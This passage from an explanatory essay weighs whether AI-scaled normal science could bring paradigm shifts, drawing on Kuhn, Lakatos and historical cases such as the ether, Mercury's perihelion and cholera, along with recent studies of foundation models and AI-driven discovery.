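# Whether scaled-up normal science can produce paradigm shifts

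## Kuhn, Lakatos and scaled-up normal science

Normal science is the research that scientists do within a framework they do not question. A paradigm shift, or scientific revolution, replaces that framework. Both terms come from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that most scientists spend their careers doing normal science and that revolutions are rare.

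AI systems now carry out some research tasks with little human help. Many copies of such a system, called an automated researcher, can run at once. The labour available for solving scientific puzzles could therefore grow a thousandfold while the frameworks stay the same, a situation called scaled-up normal science. People disagree on whether it would bring paradigm shifts sooner, delay them or make no difference, and much of the disagreement goes back to an older one about how frameworks change. The debate draws on two accounts of that change, Kuhn's and a rival account by Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics.

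### Kuhn's cycle

Kuhn called the framework a paradigm. It includes the theories, methods and standards that a research community shares, along with model solutions such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions or Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance. Students learn a science largely by working through these solutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists find new puzzles by analogy with a model solution, use its methods to attack them, and judge the result by how closely it resembles the model. In a field without a paradigm, rival schools argue over fundamentals and little knowledge accumulates.

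Once a community agrees on a paradigm, normal science begins. Kuhn called its problems "puzzles" because, as with crosswords and chess problems, the solver expects that a solution exists and that finding it depends on skill. When scientists fail to solve one, their colleagues blame them rather than the paradigm. Kuhn thought this loyalty useful because scientists who do not reopen the fundamentals can build specialised instruments and match theory to observation with a precision that nobody would otherwise seek.

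That precision exposes anomalies, results that the paradigm leads researchers not to expect and that resist explanation within it. Only someone who knows exactly what should happen can notice that it has not happened, and even then it is hard to notice. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn compares this difficulty to an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards for gradually longer times and included false ones, such as a black four of hearts. At short exposures, people nearly always identified the false cards as ordinary ones without hesitation. With longer exposures they grew uneasy, and most then saw what was wrong, sometimes suddenly, though a few never did. Even at forty times the exposure needed to recognize normal cards, people misidentified more than one in ten of the false cards.

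Most anomalies do not lead to a paradigm shift. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, astronomers predicted only half of the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics used to apply the law had been wrong and that the law could stand. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, and this time the theory was at fault, but no serious astronomer abandoned it for that reason. Kuhn had no general rule for telling in advance which anomalies matter. An anomaly may matter because it calls into question an explicit and basic claim of the paradigm, blocks some practical use (calendar reform, in the case of Copernicus), or resists solution for a very long time.

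When anomalies of this sort persist, the community may lose confidence in its paradigm, which Kuhn called a crisis. The field's leading scientists turn to the problem. Each adjusts the paradigm a little differently and has partial success, until they no longer agree on what the paradigm is. The phlogiston theory, for example, held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. By the early 1770s, Kuhn writes, there were almost as many versions of it as there were chemists working on gases. A crisis can end in three ways. Normal science may solve the problem after all, as it solved the lunar problem, though that one never became a crisis. Scientists may set the problem aside for a later generation with better tools. Or someone may propose a new candidate for paradigm, and a fight over whether to accept it follows.

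For Kuhn, a scientific revolution is the replacement of one paradigm by a competing one. He insisted that scientists drop a paradigm only for another one, after comparing both with nature and with each other, and never merely because facts contradict it. He said very little about where the new paradigm comes from. He thought the final act of invention was inscrutable, perhaps permanently, and added only that the inventors have almost always been very young or very new to the field. He conceded in a footnote that this generalisation badly needed systematic study.

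The ether makes a compact example. Nineteenth-century physicists took light to be a wave in a medium, the ether, that filled all space. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so light sent out and back along the line of that motion should take slightly longer than light sent the same distance across it. For a distance L, an Earth speed v and a light speed c, the times are

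- along the motion: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)
- across the motion: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

and they differ by about one part in two hundred million. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the difference with an instrument fine enough to show it, and did not find it. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald kept the ether and proposed that bodies moving through it shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), which cancels the difference exactly. In 1905 Albert Einstein did without the ether. He assumed that light has the same speed for every observer in uniform motion and obtained the same factor from a new account of how observers measure length and time. Where Lorentz and FitzGerald had seen a puzzle about how to apply the accepted theories, Kuhn says, Einstein saw evidence against them.

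The episode also helps explain two of Kuhn's harder ideas. One is Kuhn loss, in which the old paradigm explained something that the new one, at least at first, does not. Physicists who followed Einstein could no longer say what light waves are waves in, which the ether had explained, and they stopped asking. Kuhn held that a new paradigm must keep nearly all of the old one's power to solve quantitative problems but may give up some qualitative explanation, and the loss of the ether fits that description well.

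Incommensurability is the absence of a common measure between theories from different paradigms. For example, Lorentz and Einstein wrote down the same contraction factor, but for Lorentz it described something that happens to a body moving through the ether, while for Einstein it followed from what "length" means. Kuhn thought that neither side can compel the other by argument, because each argues from its own paradigm. He concluded that paradigm choice has no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community.

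### Lakatos's research programmes

That conclusion alarmed Lakatos. He had come to the subject through Karl Popper, who taught that scientists should say in advance which observation would make them give up a theory, and then give it up if they observe it. Lakatos agreed with Kuhn that good scientists do not behave like this, but he wanted an account that allowed for their stubbornness and still gave them reasons. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) therefore judged research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core.

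The hard core consists of the claims that the programme's members agree not to give up. In Newton's programme these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. An astronomer can't work out where to point a telescope from these laws alone. He also needs auxiliary hypotheses about the masses and positions of the planets, the refraction of light in the atmosphere, and the workings of his instruments. If a prediction fails, it follows that at least one of the laws or hypotheses is false, but not which one. The negative heuristic is a rule that forbids members to blame the hard core. They change the auxiliary hypotheses instead, so Lakatos called these the protective belt.

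Lakatos made the point with an invented story. When a planet strays slightly from its predicted path, a Newtonian supposes that an unknown small planet is pulling at it, and calculates where that planet must be. Nobody finds it, so he supposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. The satellite finds no cloud, and he questions the theory behind its instruments. He never doubts Newton's theory of gravitation. Each repair gives astronomers something new to look for, and in Lakatos's version of the story the conjectures sometimes turn out right, so he did not mean it to mock Newtonians.

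Members of a programme also have a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for making the theories more realistic. Newton began with one point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. This model contradicted his own third law, so he let both bodies revolve round their common centre of gravity. He went on to several planets, then to balls instead of points (the mathematics delayed his *Principia* by more than a decade), then to spinning balls and to the pull of the planets on one another. Very little of this was a response to awkward observations. Newton knew from the start that his early models were false and roughly how he would replace them. In Lakatos's account, much of what Kuhn described as puzzle-solving is carrying out such a plan.

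Some programmes deserve the loyalty and others do not, and Lakatos thought he could tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out his two conditions:

- The programme must be theoretically progressive: each new theory in the series predicts facts that its predecessor did not lead anyone to expect.
- It must be empirically progressive: some of those predictions prove true.

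A programme that meets both conditions is progressive. Otherwise it is degenerating, and its members spend their time fitting their theories to facts that others have found.

Halley's comet was one of Lakatos's favourite examples. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) recalled that when Newton published his theory, many people took comets for warnings from God, while a little-known theory of Kepler's had them travelling in straight lines. Under Newton's theory, some comets move in ellipses and must return. Edmond Halley used the theory to compute the orbits of recorded comets and found that those of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed nearly the same path. He concluded that they were one comet, which came back about every 75 or 76 years, and forecast its next return for around the end of 1758. Lakatos exaggerates the feat, saying that Halley needed only a short stretch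 of the comet's path and calculated the return seventy-two years ahead and "to the minute". An astronomer saw the comet in December 1758, after Newton and Halley had both died. Nobody working from a rival theory had given any reason to expect its return. Lakatos gave a correct prediction of this kind far more weight than any number of observations of falling stones.

### Conversion or reason

Lakatos objected that Kuhn had made theory change a matter of conversion. He argued that if there are always many anomalies, and no rule determines when they become serious, then a crisis is only a contagious panic and a revolution is a matter for "mob psychology". His own explanation was that when one research programme progresses and its rival degenerates, scientists tend to join the progressive one, and have good reason to.

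The charge overstates what Kuhn held. Kuhn said that a new paradigm must solve most of the problems that caused the crisis and that revolutions increase the number and importance of solved puzzles overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he repudiated the sociologists who took him to mean that politics decides scientific disputes. He made the narrower claim that there are no rules for weighing one solved puzzle against another that would oblige every reasonable scientist to change sides at the same time.

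Lakatos could not supply such rules either. He admitted that a new programme may take decades to show results, that a degenerating one may recover, and that scientists who stay with it in the meantime are not being dishonest. His test is therefore of limited help to a scientist who has to decide this year what to work on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Lakatos gives an awkward example. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that researchers who explained group differences in IQ by environment were running a degenerating programme. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

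Kuhn replied that Lakatos had restated Kuhn's view in new terms. This is partly right, and Lakatos himself allowed that a research programme could pass for a tidied-up paradigm. But two remaining differences affect what extra labour can do. Kuhn expected one paradigm to dominate a mature field in normal times, whereas Lakatos saw competing programmes in nearly every period, so on his account a field's next framework may already exist as a neglected programme. Lakatos also said outsiders could check whether a programme's new predictions come true, while Kuhn referred them to the judgement of the scientific community.

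### What extra labour might do

The human research workforce grows slowly because each researcher needs about twenty years of schooling and then several more of supervised work. Training an AI system is expensive, but the developer pays for it once, and every further copy needs only the computing power to run it. Each copy starts with all the skill of the original and works day and night. The research workforce can then grow as fast as companies add chips and make their software more efficient. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. A thousandfold increase is a conjecture, though not far-fetched if automated researchers become good enough to stand in for people. The growth would be uneven, because it applies to reasoning, calculation and programming, while clinical trials and telescope observations would take as long as they do now.

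Suppose puzzle-solving labour in a field grows a thousandfold while the paradigm stays in place. Does the next paradigm shift come sooner, later, or at the same time, measured in calendar time? Even if every revolution came to need a hundred times as much labour as before, a workforce a thousand times larger would reach the next one in a tenth of the time. But a revolution requires someone to produce the new framework, someone to recognise its worth, and a community to adopt it, and more labour can help with one of these without helping with another.

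In one case from chemistry, the hard part was producing the framework. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights were not, and for most of the century his followers blamed impure samples and worked at purifying them. They assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues gave up that assumption and accepted that atoms of different weight can behave identically in every chemical reaction. Lakatos, who tells the story, adds that this step was a by-product of progress in a distant research programme. A thousand times as many chemists would certainly have purified more samples, but it is much harder to say whether one of them would have thought to question the assumption.

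A new framework can be accepted long after it is proposed. In 1802 Thomas Young claimed that his double-slit experiment settled the dispute between the wave theory of light and Newton's particle theory. Other physicists accepted this only much later, after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory further and the Newtonians had failed to keep up. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearer stars shift position slightly over each year, but nobody detected this until 1838. Extra labour looks more promising here, because a young framework needs a great deal of ordinary development before anybody can judge it fairly, and automated researchers might do in months what took Fresnel's generation years. However, they would have to choose which young framework to develop, and a larger workforce may well produce more bad candidates along with the good one.

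Whether scientists adopt a new paradigm depends on persuasion as well as evidence. In 1925 Dayton Miller used his presidential address to the American Physical Society to claim overwhelming evidence for motion through the ether, and his audience continued to accept Einstein's theory of relativity. They turned out to be right, but a scientific community can reject good evidence in the same way. It is also unclear whose agreement would count in a field where automated researchers do most of the work.

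There are four positions on this question. Some people hold that puzzle-solvers depend on their paradigm to recognise a solution, so no amount of puzzle-solving can produce a replacement. Others draw on Kuhn's own mechanism and expect more normal science to expose anomalies sooner and so bring on the next revolution earlier. A third group regards discovery as a kind of search and expects a large enough workforce, trying enough alternatives, to find the new framework. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI systems by reward), represents the fourth view, which is that AI research already has its lasting paradigm in search and learning, his name for the general methods that keep improving as computing power grows.

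## The case that more puzzle-solving cannot supply a new framework

Two writers have recently argued that current AI methods will solve puzzles within existing paradigms without replacing them. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, wrote *The Einstein AI model* (2025) in response to a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf expects current methods to produce "a country of yes-men on servers" instead.

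His evidence is partly autobiographical. He was a top student who could guess the exam questions, but his inability to question what he had learned made him a mediocre researcher, which shocked him. He thinks people are wrong to picture Newton or Einstein as a very good student scaled up. Language models resemble the good student because they fill in the gaps between things people already know, and their developers grade them on exams with known answers. According to Fortune (2025), he later told an audience that in great discoveries, people want the most interesting answer, not the most likely one.

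Wolf uses "paradigm shift" more loosely than Kuhn did. He counts one or two a year and includes the gene-editing method CRISPR, which began when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier found a new use for a bacterial immune system. CRISPR transformed laboratory work but did not replace the framework of molecular biology. An AI system could match that achievement and still be far from replacing a framework the way Copernicus did.

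In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (2026), Alvin Djajadikerta warns of "hypernormal science", in which scientists get ever better at prediction within existing models while losing the ability to ask new kinds of question. His example is James Clerk Maxwell, who in the nineteenth century replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations. The equations implied waves that nobody had detected, and these waves later made radio possible. Djajadikerta says a system trained on the electromagnetic measurements of the time might have predicted them all without ever finding radio. In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Jeannot similarly worries that AI will produce a flood of incremental results while paradigm shifts become rarer, though he leaves open whether AI can produce one.

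In the master's thesis *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Scientific Discoveries?*, Lauman-Lairson (2019) uses Kuhn's terms to argue that AI makes puzzle-solving discoveries but not "conceptual" ones, which change how scientists conceive of the data. For example, a program called Arrowsmith linked medical papers showing that fish oil improves circulation with others showing that Raynaud's disease restricts it, which suggested that fish oil might help patients with the disease. Lauman-Lairson compares this to filling a blank in the periodic table. The thesis covers only systems from 2019 or earlier, so its conclusion about what AI can do is out of date, but the distinction between the two kinds of discovery is still useful.

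The case rests on three arguments, which concern the data, the aim of prediction and the judging of ideas.

### Records in the old vocabulary

A paradigm shapes what scientists think is relevant, and therefore what they record. Anyone who analyses the records later inherits those choices. Djajadikerta illustrates this with William Farr, a physician and statistician who studied London's cholera epidemic of 1849. Farr believed, like most doctors of his time, that foul air caused disease. He compared cholera deaths with each district's height above the Thames and found roughly 100 deaths per 10,000 people in the lowest districts and fewer than 10 in the highest. He concluded that foul air collected on low ground.

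The pattern was real, but the low districts were also closer to the contaminated river. If deaths depend only on how dirty the water is, and the water gets dirtier as the ground gets lower, a formula based on elevation will predict deaths well. That formula will fit the theory of foul air as well as the theory of foul water, and a thousand more analysts working on the same heights and deaths could not tell which theory was right. Djajadikerta grants that an AI system trained on Farr's records could have forecast which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest. But he says it could not have arrived at a waterborne microorganism, because nobody had recorded such a variable. That discovery took the work of Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch with microscopes and culture dishes.

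He sees the same limit in recent systems. In 2023 Google DeepMind used a neural network called GNoME to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures, but most came from swapping one element for another in a known type of structure.

The argument applies equally to human analysts and AI systems if they have to work with existing records, but it has much less force against researchers who can collect new ones. In 1854 John Snow found streets in south London where two water companies supplied neighbouring houses. One company drew from a filthy stretch of the Thames, and the other had moved its intake upstream. The neighbours lived at the same elevation and breathed the same air. Snow went from door to door to learn which company supplied the houses where people had died, and found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses for the dirty supply against 37 for the cleaner one. A larger workforce could do far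 more of this ordinary labour.

But Snow knew what to ask at each door because he had argued since 1849 that cholera spread through water. Without that idea, investigators might have spent the extra labour measuring the air more precisely. Farr's own report also compared the districts by their water supply, and he still treated elevation as the main factor, so a missing variable was not the whole problem.

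Djajadikerta claims too much in a second example, saying that an AI system trained on centuries of breeders' records would never discover the gene as a discrete unit of inheritance. Gregor Mendel came close to that discovery using traits that any breeder would have recognised. In one experiment, his hybrid peas gave 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones. From ratios like this, close to three to one, he inferred that each parent passes on one of two discrete factors. The concept was new, although breeders already had the words to describe the data. Mendel did have to arrange his crosses so that the ratio would show, which again favours researchers who can run experiments. Self-driving laboratories already let AI systems run some experiments by directing robotic instruments, though Djajadikerta notes that most of these laboratories work in a single experimental domain.

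### Prediction without the law

Even with good data, a system may predict well and miss the underlying law. Kepler could predict the planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses, but Newton explained the ellipses by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a foundation model, which is trained once on a large body of data and then adapted to many tasks, would make the same step. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

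Vafa and colleagues then tested how the model extended its training to new tasks. In Newton's mechanics, everything about an orbit follows from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Someone who thinks in those terms and learns a new quantity from a few examples will expect similar values for orbits in similar states. The researchers invented 100 quantities that depended on the state and trained a separate copy of the model on 100 examples of each. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

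They also trained the model to predict the gravitational force itself. To find the law behind its answers, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. For a planet and a sun with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, the true law and one of the five were

- Newton's law: F ∝ m₁m₂/r²
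- the formula from one sample: F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

The second formula leaves out the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

Djajadikerta reports that the model "acquired no representation of gravity", which is stronger than the study's finding. Vafa and colleagues measured how the model extrapolates and deliberately did not search its internal activity, because a network can carry information that it does not use.

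Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, did look inside the model, and traced part of the failure to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were adjacent. Working with simpler simulated orbits, Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the model was given. With 100, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's method, while with only two it encoded the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999), as in Newton's.

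So a general-purpose network trained only to predict can learn to compute the Newtonian force. However, the model given up to 100 positions predicted more accurately, so a developer selecting for accuracy would have kept that Keplerian model and discarded the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need no more, and they found the force because they knew to look for it. They concede that an autonomous AI physicist would need a way to extract the law without such help.

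Newton's law would also not have improved the predictions of a model trained only on these simulations. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it is small, so every simulated orbit was an exact ellipse, which Kepler's geometry described completely. Newton's law predicts better than Kepler's where the planets disturb one another, and it also covers falling bodies on Earth, but the simulations included neither.

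For these reasons the study shows a limit of one training objective on one kind of data, and provides little evidence about what extra labour could do. An automated researcher could apply symbolic regression to its own predictions and reject any law that changed from sample to sample. Djajadikerta himself describes AI Feynman, a program that looks for the simplest equation that fits a set of data. It recovered all 100 test equations drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software had found 71. But people had cleaned the data and chosen the variables, and physicists already knew the equations. Finding the law is puzzle-solving once someone has decided to measure mass and distance.

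### Judging new ideas

A workforce that produces thousands of ideas has to decide which ones to pursue. Djajadikerta considers "AI scientists", systems that carry out a whole project from the literature search to the finished paper. He says that, without a better measure, they must score an idea by its agreement with existing science, for example by whether it passes a simulated peer review. A new framework would get a low score because it conflicts with existing science, which is also why human referees have so often resisted new frameworks. Lauman-Lairson makes the point through Kuhn's comparison with political revolutions. Just as revolutionaries cannot justify overthrowing a constitution by its own procedures, scientists cannot settle when to revise a framework by its own rules, and have to rely on their wider goals and values.

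Extra labour may not help here, and Jeannot gives a reason to think it could do harm. Human researchers make largely independent mistakes because they differ in training, equipment and incentives. If agents built on the same model propose the hypotheses, run the experiments and check the results, they have the same blind spots at every stage, and adding more of them adds little independent judgment. Elsewhere in the essay, however, Jeannot says AI systems are free from the biases that lead whole research communities to miss promising directions. He does not explain how both claims can be true.

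The dispute over "move 37" is about the same issue. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked to experts like a mistake until it proved strong. The program estimated that a human player had about a one in ten thousand chance of choosing it. Some people cite the move as proof that AI already has Einstein's kind of originality. Wolf replies that it was a straight-A answer to a problem defined by the rules of Go, and that matching Einstein's work would mean inventing a game as good as Go.

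AlphaGo did not change the rules of Go, but its unconventional move shows that a system trained on human examples can depart from human opinion. AlphaGo learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself, with winning as the only test, so expert approval did not affect its score. Science has no such fixed measure of success. Djajadikerta points out that chess has simple rules and very complicated winning strategies, while a winning scientific theory may be quite simple (special relativity has two postulates) and nobody can state in advance the rules by which it wins.

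He considers some candidates for a better score. Experiments are slow and don't always separate two frameworks. Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's relativity, for example, both fitted the known results. Simplicity can mislead. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, a sphere of positive charge dotted with electrons, was simple and matched what was known, but it soon proved wrong. Lakatos's test of successful new predictions seems to measure something better than agreement with current opinion, but it may take decades to produce a result. The argument about judging ideas is therefore strong against a system that relies on simulated peer review, but it does not show that no better score exists. Human scientists have also had revolutions without one.

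### Recombination and credit for discovery

Some of the material for new frameworks already exists in other fields. Djajadikerta observes that Darwin borrowed from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics. An AI model trained on the literature of every field is well placed to make such connections. Jeannot reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. When Wolf wrote his essay, he could still say that language models had generated no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. But he set a higher standard for a breakthrough in mathematics, which was a connection between fields that opens a new area of research. The Erdős result connects fields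 but has not so far opened a new area.

Jeannot objects that special relativity required physicists to abandon old concepts, which no recombination of them could achieve. The history gives him some support. Henri Poincaré, widely considered the leading mathematician of the day, arrived at much of the same mathematics as Einstein but kept the ether. More skill at deriving consequences would not have helped him, since he already had the equations. But the missing step was short, and a system could try giving up one assumption after another. It would again need a good way to score these attempts, to recognise which was worth developing.

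Some philosophers go further than Wolf and deny that AI systems can make any discoveries, because they lack competence in the field, insight into their own limits or general knowledge. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reply that human discoverers commonly have these traits but don't need them to make a discovery. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed a recurring oddity in the charts from a new radio telescope. She could not explain it and understood its significance only later, yet people rightly credit her with discovering the pulsar. Duede and Friedman conclude that to discover something is either to reveal a gap in what people know or to bridge one they have already identified.

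They argue that, by that standard, an AI system has already made a discovery. The problem was to pack items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. Researchers had a language model write packing rules as short programs, tested each program and gave the best ones back to the model to improve, for about a million rounds. This produced a rule that nobody had considered, which packs items tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use.

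If Duede and Friedman are right, an AI system would not need Einstein's understanding, or what Wolf calls his "guts", to produce a new framework, but that does not show that it could produce one. In both of their AI examples, the packing rule and an imagined success in predicting protein structures, the AI bridges a gap that people had specified beforehand. In the packing case, people also supplied the score, the number of bins. Bell Burnell paid close attention to routine measurements and revealed a gap that nobody had specified, which is how Kuhn thought normal science turns up its anomalies.

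## The case that normal science brings on its own revolutions

In 1959 Kuhn spoke at a conference in Utah on how to identify creative scientists. The psychologists there praised divergent thinking, the freedom to go off in many directions. Kuhn replied that science depends just as much on convergent thinking, by which he meant long work inside a tradition the scientist accepts. He called the lecture "The Essential Tension", after the strain between the two. In its main passage, reproduced on the website Art & Organism, he says that work within a deep tradition seems to produce more "tradition-shattering novelties" than work without shared standards. He thought such work was far better than any other at finding where a theory is in trouble and keeping scientists' attention there.

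Kuhn took the argument further in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Scientists doing normal science do not aim for novelty, yet they keep finding things that nobody expected. He concluded that research under a paradigm must be an especially effective way of bringing about paradigm change. If so, the good student whom Wolf describes can contribute to revolutions without questioning what he has learned, by working so carefully that somebody notices when results do not fit it.

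For example, Wilhelm Röntgen was doing ordinary research on cathode rays in November 1895 when a coated screen some way from his shielded apparatus began to glow, which nothing he knew about cathode rays had led him to expect. He hardly left the laboratory for seven weeks, and then announced a new kind of radiation, X-rays. At least one other investigator had seen the glow before him without making the discovery. Kuhn adds that many European laboratories had similar equipment and must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it. Repeating the standard experiments more often would have produced more X-rays, but would not necessarily have led anyone to discover them.

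### Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds

The orbit of Mercury shows how much routine work an anomaly can require. Mercury moves in an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, creeps slowly round. In Newton's theory the pull of the other planets causes this creep, so an astronomer who wants to predict it must first know their masses and orbits. Working those out was normal science, and it took generations. The modern figures, in arcseconds (3,600 to a degree) per century, are:

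| Source of the motion | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Pull of Venus | 278 |
| Pull of Jupiter | 154 |
| Pull of the Earth | 90 |
| Pull of the other planets | 10 |
| Newtonian total | 532 |
| Observed motion | 575 |
| Unexplained | 43 |

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier analyzed timings of Mercury's passages across the face of the Sun that went back to 1697. He found that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun advanced 38 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian theory predicted. Simon Newcomb corrected this excess to 43 arcseconds in 1882. At that rate, the error takes about 8,400 years to reach one degree. Astronomers could recognize it only because they had calculated how much of the observed advance of 575 arcseconds per century Newtonian theory explained.

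Astronomers then tried to remove the discrepancy. Raising the mass of Venus by about 15 per cent would have done so, but it would have made their account of the Earth's motion wrong. Le Verrier had found Neptune in 1846 by assuming that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus, so he proposed one or more small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Observers searched for such a planet, which they called Vulcan, for decades and never confirmed a sighting. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. That fit Mercury's orbit, but more exact work on the Moon's motion soon ruled it out.

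In November 1915 Einstein calculated the motion from his new theory of gravitation, general relativity. In that theory the perihelion advances on each orbit by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds, and the formula contains no number that Einstein could adjust to fit.

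Mercury's case supports Kuhn on how anomalies are discovered, but it is a poor example of an anomaly causing a revolution. In *The Response to Crisis*, another chapter of *Structure*, Kuhn says that Mercury had no role in creating the crisis that relativity ended. That crisis came from the physics of light and the ether. Mercury's extra motion was known for 56 years before a theory explained it, and it then became evidence for that theory. If a field with ten times as many astronomers had found it in 1800, it might just have gone unexplained for longer.

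### Would more labour bring crises sooner?

If normal science exposes anomalies and anomalies cause crises, as Kuhn argued, then doing more normal science each year should bring the next crisis closer. This is an inference from his account, and Kuhn himself did not claim that a larger workforce would have revolutions sooner. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) gives one reason for caution. Kuhn's argument relies on assumptions that held for individuals working within isolated disciplines. Thousands of copies of one AI model, trained on the literature of every discipline, are a very different workforce.

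The inference also assumes that extra labour keeps exposing anomalies, and Kuhn's account of oxygen shows how it might not. In the 1770s chemists tested the "goodness" of air by mixing two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring what was left. Ordinary air left about one volume, and so did the new gas that Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier had obtained from heated mercury oxide, so both men took it for a form of ordinary air. More assistants repeating the standard test would only have confirmed the mistake. The difference appeared only later, when Priestley, partly by accident, tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained.

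Suppose, though, that extra labour does expose anomalies at a steady rate. It also resolves them. A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows what follows. Let

- L be the number of researchers,
- g the number of puzzles each one tries in a year,
- f the share of those puzzles that resist solution and become anomalies,
- r the yearly chance, per researcher, of resolving any given anomaly,
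- A the number of anomalies standing at a given time.

The researchers add L·g·f anomalies a year and remove L·r·A, so

dA/dt = L(gf − rA).

The stock stops changing when gf = rA, that is, at A = gf/r. The number of researchers does not appear in this result. With g = 1, f = 0.05 and r = 0.001, the stock settles at 50 anomalies, whatever the size of the field. Starting from none, it follows A(t) = (gf/r)(1 − e^(−Lrt)), so a larger field only gets there faster:

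| Researchers | Anomalies after 5 years | Years to reach 40 | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 16 | 50 |
| 1,000 | almost 50 | 1.6 | 50 |

If the community loses confidence at 40 anomalies, ten times the labour brings the crisis ten times sooner, but if it can tolerate 60, the crisis never comes, however many researchers there are. A crisis would then require f to rise or r to fall as scientists extend the paradigm to new areas. Doubling f or halving r, for example, would raise the long-run stock of anomalies from 50 to 100. If f and r depend on how much work the field has done in total, a larger workforce reaches the values that produce a crisis sooner, so more labour again brings the crisis forward.

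The levelling-off depends on the assumption that researchers resolve more anomalies each year as more pile up, which may be too generous. If they can resolve only a fixed number per head, s, then dA/dt = L(gf − s), and whenever gf exceeds s the stock grows without limit, and grows faster in a larger field. A fixed threshold for crisis is also a simplification. Kuhn points out that Lavoisier recorded his doubts about the phlogiston theory in a sealed note in 1772, before the full extent of the trouble was public. A very minor breakdown was apparently enough for him, while Copernicus and Einstein worked in fields whose troubles had long been known.

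### A simulated paradigm

In *The Growth of Knowledge* (1982), John Sterman, a management scholar at MIT who specialises in simulating systems with feedback, built a much fuller model to check whether Kuhn's mechanism could produce the cycle Kuhn described. He published a journal version in 1985. His simulated field has 500 scientists, five of whom start with a new paradigm. Their initial confidence in it is 0.5 on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

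The central assumption is that a paradigm gets harder to apply the further scientists take it from the problems it was made for. After they have solved S puzzles, the average new puzzle costs

D = 2(1 + S/400) person-years.

A paradigm never runs out of puzzles, but they get harder to solve. An anomaly is a puzzle that has resisted solution for long enough, and how long depends on scientists' confidence in the paradigm. The model compares the difficulty of puzzles with a benchmark of 4 person-years when scientists are in doubt and 40 when they are certain.

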